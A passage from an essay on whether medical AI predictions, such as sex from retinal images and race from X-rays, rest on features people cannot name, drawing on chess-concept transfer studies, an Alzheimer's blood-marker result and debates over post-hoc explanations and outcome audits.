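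A stronger conclusion is that the network relies on a feature people have no name for. To support this, researchers would first have to isolate the feature, for example as one control in an image generator. They would then have to show that it changes the network's score, differs between men and women in new photographs, and appears in networks trained separately. Experts who studied many examples would also have to fail to describe it. Some of the changes that puzzled Lang and colleagues' panel may reflect such features, but the panel was small and nobody has run the other tests on those changes.

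If a pattern has no name, that is only a temporary obstacle. Once researchers have isolated the pattern, they can name it, write a program that measures it and collect examples. Interpretability would face a lasting limit only if people also failed to learn the pattern from thousands of examples with feedback.

The remaining possibility is that the basis of the prediction has no short description. Every cue might be as ordinary as the width of a vessel, but there might be a hundred of them, as in the arithmetic of weak cues. Researchers could test this by plotting the AUROC of a simple model against the number of named features it receives. It would be good evidence if the curve rose slowly to 0.97 and no small group of features accounted for most of the rise. Researchers would then have explained every cue, though no one could hold the whole explanation in mind.

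Failing to find a short description doesn't prove that none exists. A compact rule produced the labels for Casper's transformer, but the solvers saw no feasible way to recover that rule from the network.

The best-supported explanation for the retinal predictions is that researchers have not yet found the features behind them, because even small studies keep finding real differences. For race in X-rays, a long list of overlapping cues seems more likely, because removing any one region or level of detail leaves much of the signal. Neither case yet provides good evidence that the predictions rely on something people could not name or learn.

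### Are some patterns foreign to people?

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner takes seriously the idea that networks detect useful patterns that people find inscrutable. Buckner asks whether science should investigate such patterns as real features of the world or discard them as artefacts of how networks process data. A pattern's success at prediction doesn't settle this question. For the retina, measurements in new people and the timing of changes during puberty could help to settle it.

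In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2019) describes how easy Olah, one of the founders of modern interpretability research, expects models to be to understand as they become more capable. In Olah's view, very simple models are easy to understand, but somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the right concepts properly. Stronger models form clearer concepts up to roughly human performance, beyond which the concepts are "still crisp but now quite alien".

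In the comments, Olah said he hoped that people could grasp such abstractions with enough effort, though the effort would keep growing. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* compares full interpretability to turning a network back into readable computer code, which might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system. People could read any part of such code, even though it would have no short description.

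Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, replied that the evidence for increasingly clear concepts was weak. It came largely from image classifiers whose concepts looked familiar, although nobody could say in detail how the networks computed them. Filan added that a system can use simple concepts that are hard to recover from its parts, just as neuroscientists can't read a person's concepts from the wiring of the brain. Similarly, the difficulty of finding a feature in the 22 million weights of a network trained on retinal images isn't evidence that the feature is strange.

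Researchers can look for alien concepts in chess programs, which have long played better than people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) examined a program that learned only by playing against itself, and found that probes could still recover many human chess concepts from its activations. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Human concepts such as control of the centre could be read from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50% to 65%.

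A failed probe for a human concept doesn't show what the network represents in its place. The deeper layers may be drifting towards alien representations, as Lomasov and colleagues describe, but they may also have discarded information that was no longer needed to choose a move, or stored it in a form the probes could not read.

A method can also be strange to people and still have a short description. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small network that learned to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, as people do with hours on a clock. The network used Fourier transforms, which rewrite numbers as combinations of waves, where a person would add and carry. Researchers understood this only after examining the network's internal computations.

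Sharkey and colleagues expect people and networks to use different representations, and they treat this as the reason for interpretability research. They break a network into parts, describe what each part does and test the descriptions. They define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on unusual inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it. By this standard, researchers could understand a feature identified only by a number, as long as they could say what it does.

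### Teaching grandmasters what a chess program learned

The clearest evidence against a general barrier comes from Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They searched AlphaZero for chess concepts absent from human play, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

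To choose a move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations of the game. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with ones it rejected. They searched for a direction v in its activations that satisfies

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred continuation and z⁻ for those along a rejected one. Among the directions that fit, they chose one with few active components. Such a direction represents something that the preferred plan increases, and it requires no human label.

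They then filtered the candidate concepts in two stages. A concept passed the first stage if training on examples of it improved an early, weaker version of AlphaZero on new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. A concept passed the second stage if it was easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's own games than from human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

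Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody explained the concepts verbally or told them which puzzles shared a concept. In one example, most players would press an attack on the king, but AlphaZero withdraws its queen to regroup on the other side of the board.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
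|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for counterintuitive moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero games would have tested this. Four players and a small set of concepts chosen for being teachable are too little evidence for the conclusion in the 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is ultimately not beyond human grasp.

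The study still matters to the argument because it suggests that people can learn a concept without being able to name it. Schut and colleagues found the concepts hard to put into words and admitted that it may not be clear what the puzzles for one concept have in common, but the grandmasters apparently learned something from the puzzles. If the same is true of the retina, ophthalmologists might be able to learn an unnamed feature from examples.

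Chess has an advantage over retinal photographs, though, because a grandmaster can follow the later moves and see why the first one was good. A photograph labelled "male" comes with no such reasoning, so the learner can only compare it with other photographs.

### A candidate blood marker for Alzheimer's disease

In medicine, the closest thing to a success is Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026). Goodfire, an interpretability company, examined Pleiades, a model made by the biotechnology company Prima Mente. Pleiades has 7 billion weights and reads DNA fragments that cells release into the blood. A classifier built on it learned to detect Alzheimer's disease from the blood of 81 people, about half of whom had it.

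Researchers already knew that methylation, a chemical marking of DNA, differs in Alzheimer's, and Goodfire expected it to be the main signal. Probes showed that the model's activations contained information about both methylation and the length of each DNA fragment. Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder and used gradients to find which of its features affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

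Goodfire then ran a test much like the fifth criterion. It computed 2,478 measurements of fragment length, kept the 11 that were consistently useful in the training data, and combined them in a weighted sum. It tested this model and several alternatives on 25 people from a separate study.

| Information in the simple model | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
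| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell that released the DNA | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The combined model did no better than chance on Parkinson's disease (0.51), so it probably doesn't detect brain disease in general. But with 25 people, the intervals are very wide, and the intervals for fragment length and methylation overlap. Goodfire also warns that fragment length may vary with something other than the disease, such as how researchers collected the data.

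This case meets some of the five criteria better than the retina case does. The cue has a name, anyone with the right equipment can measure it, and there is some evidence that it differs between patients and other people. The gradients suggest that it drives the model's predictions, though changing the fragments and running the model again would give stronger evidence. It is hard to tell how much of the full model's accuracy the simple model recovers. The trade publication GEN reports an 89% success rate for Pleiades, but that figure combines early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's and is not an AUROC.

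The result also suggests why predictions from retinal images are harder to explain. Fragment length was already a standard measurement in cancer research, so Goodfire could name the right features once it had found them. Its contribution was to pick one known quantity out of many. An ophthalmologist looking at an unfamiliar feature of the optic disc has far fewer known quantities to choose from.

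### Are explanations made after training worth having?

Some critics doubt that doctors should rely on explanations of this sort at all. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, summarise an objection by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021). Explanation methods can be useful for studying a model's general behaviour but not for judging a single patient's result, because users often can't tell whether an explanation of one case makes sense and fall back on intuition. (Marzyeh Ghassemi and Lauren Oakden-Rayner also worked on the X-ray study with Gichoya.)

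Cinà and colleagues reply that the problem mostly concerns images, where a single pixel means nothing. If an explanation identifies a patient's blood sugar as the reason for a prediction, a doctor can judge whether that is sensible. This is a reasonable defence of explanations for medical records, but the criticism still applies to hidden attributes, because a doctor who sees a highlighted optic disc doesn't know what a male disc should look like. In the retinal research, heat maps gave researchers ideas to test across many people but never explained an individual prediction, which fits the critics' distinction well.

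*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) objects more broadly to explanations added after a model is built. It argues that they can perpetuate bad practice, so developers should build models that people can understand from the start. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) quotes Rudin's central argument that an explanation completely faithful to a model would be equal to it, so nobody would need the original.

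Rudin's objection holds for perfect copies, but a useful explanation can be much shorter than the model and give practically the same answers. Gabriel Goh, commenting on evhub's post, proposed such a standard, which is close to the fifth criterion: an interpretable version must be able to replace the original network with no loss of accuracy. The objection is strongest against explanations that fall far short of this standard, including all the current ones for the retina.

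Hatherley and colleagues defend imperfect explanations on the grounds that scientists learn from simplified models that are literally false. They cite a study in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the AI also highlighted regions of the X-ray. This benefit would probably disappear if the AI were predicting an attribute radiologists cannot see, because they would find nothing to check in the highlighted region.

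*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) questions whether high-stakes decisions ever require a black box and advises developers to aim for an interpretable model that is just as accurate. Rudin's alternative may be possible for predicting sex from retinal images, but nobody has built a fully interpretable model that matches a standard network. The existing one is a weighted sum of measurements with an AUROC of 0.78. Ilanchezian and colleagues' BagNet did as well as a standard network, but it is interpretable only down to the level of an image patch.

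### Using accurate tools without an explanation

The philosopher Alex John London (2019) argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that medicine can do without explanations if it has good evidence of accuracy. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* reports a related argument that insisting on explanations might restrict machines to reasoning that people can already do.

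Cinà and colleagues answer that medicine doesn't accept all its tools without understanding how they work, as it once did with aspirin. Only trained specialists may operate X-ray machines, because someone has to know how the equipment can go wrong. They add that explanations can help developers discard an implausible model before an expensive clinical trial.

The hip fracture network of Badgeley and colleagues supports both sides. Its apparent ability to detect fractures vanished once the researchers matched patients on other variables. They found the problem by testing the network, without explaining how it worked, as London would hope. But they had to suspect the right variables before they could match patients on them. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote sensibly suggests that the lack of an explanation matters when it threatens a model's performance in new settings or the decisions doctors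 make with it.

### Misuse that a reviewer can't see

Doctors who supervise an AI system are supposed to notice when it goes wrong. According to the preprint of the X-ray study, if a model used race to misdiagnose Black patients, a radiologist looking at the same X-rays would not be able to tell. The radiologist might catch an individual wrong diagnosis, but nothing in the image would show that the model's errors depended on race.

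In their published article, Gichoya and colleagues claim more than their evidence supports. They write that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes for different racial groups, but they tested whether networks can predict race, not whether diagnoses depend on it. They acknowledge that they established no new disparities.

The worry doesn't depend on that claim, because it requires only that misuse could occur unnoticed. The best reply is that a hospital can audit outcomes by group without knowing anything about the cue. Gichoya and colleagues themselves call for audits by race, sex and age.

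But audits need a lot of data. Suppose a network misses 10% of the sick patients in a large group and 15% in a smaller one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a hospital needs about 400 sick patients from the smaller group, however many it has from the larger. The Stanford collection includes 3,147 Black patients. If one in twenty had the disease, about 160 would be sick, which is enough to detect a doubled miss rate but probably not a difference between 10% and 15%.

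Records of race are also often incomplete. Race was missing for 28% of the patients in the Stanford collection and 15% of those in Boston, and Gichoya and colleagues ask that datasets include it where possible. An audit is impossible for an attribute that nobody has thought to record. The diagnoses used as the correct answers must also be right, because if doctors have missed a disease more often in one group, a network that repeats their mistakes will look accurate.

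An audit also covers only the patients and conditions in its data. The hospital can't tell from past error rates which change in scanners or patients would make a network's errors unequal. Knowing which cues the network uses would help the hospital predict which changes would have this effect.
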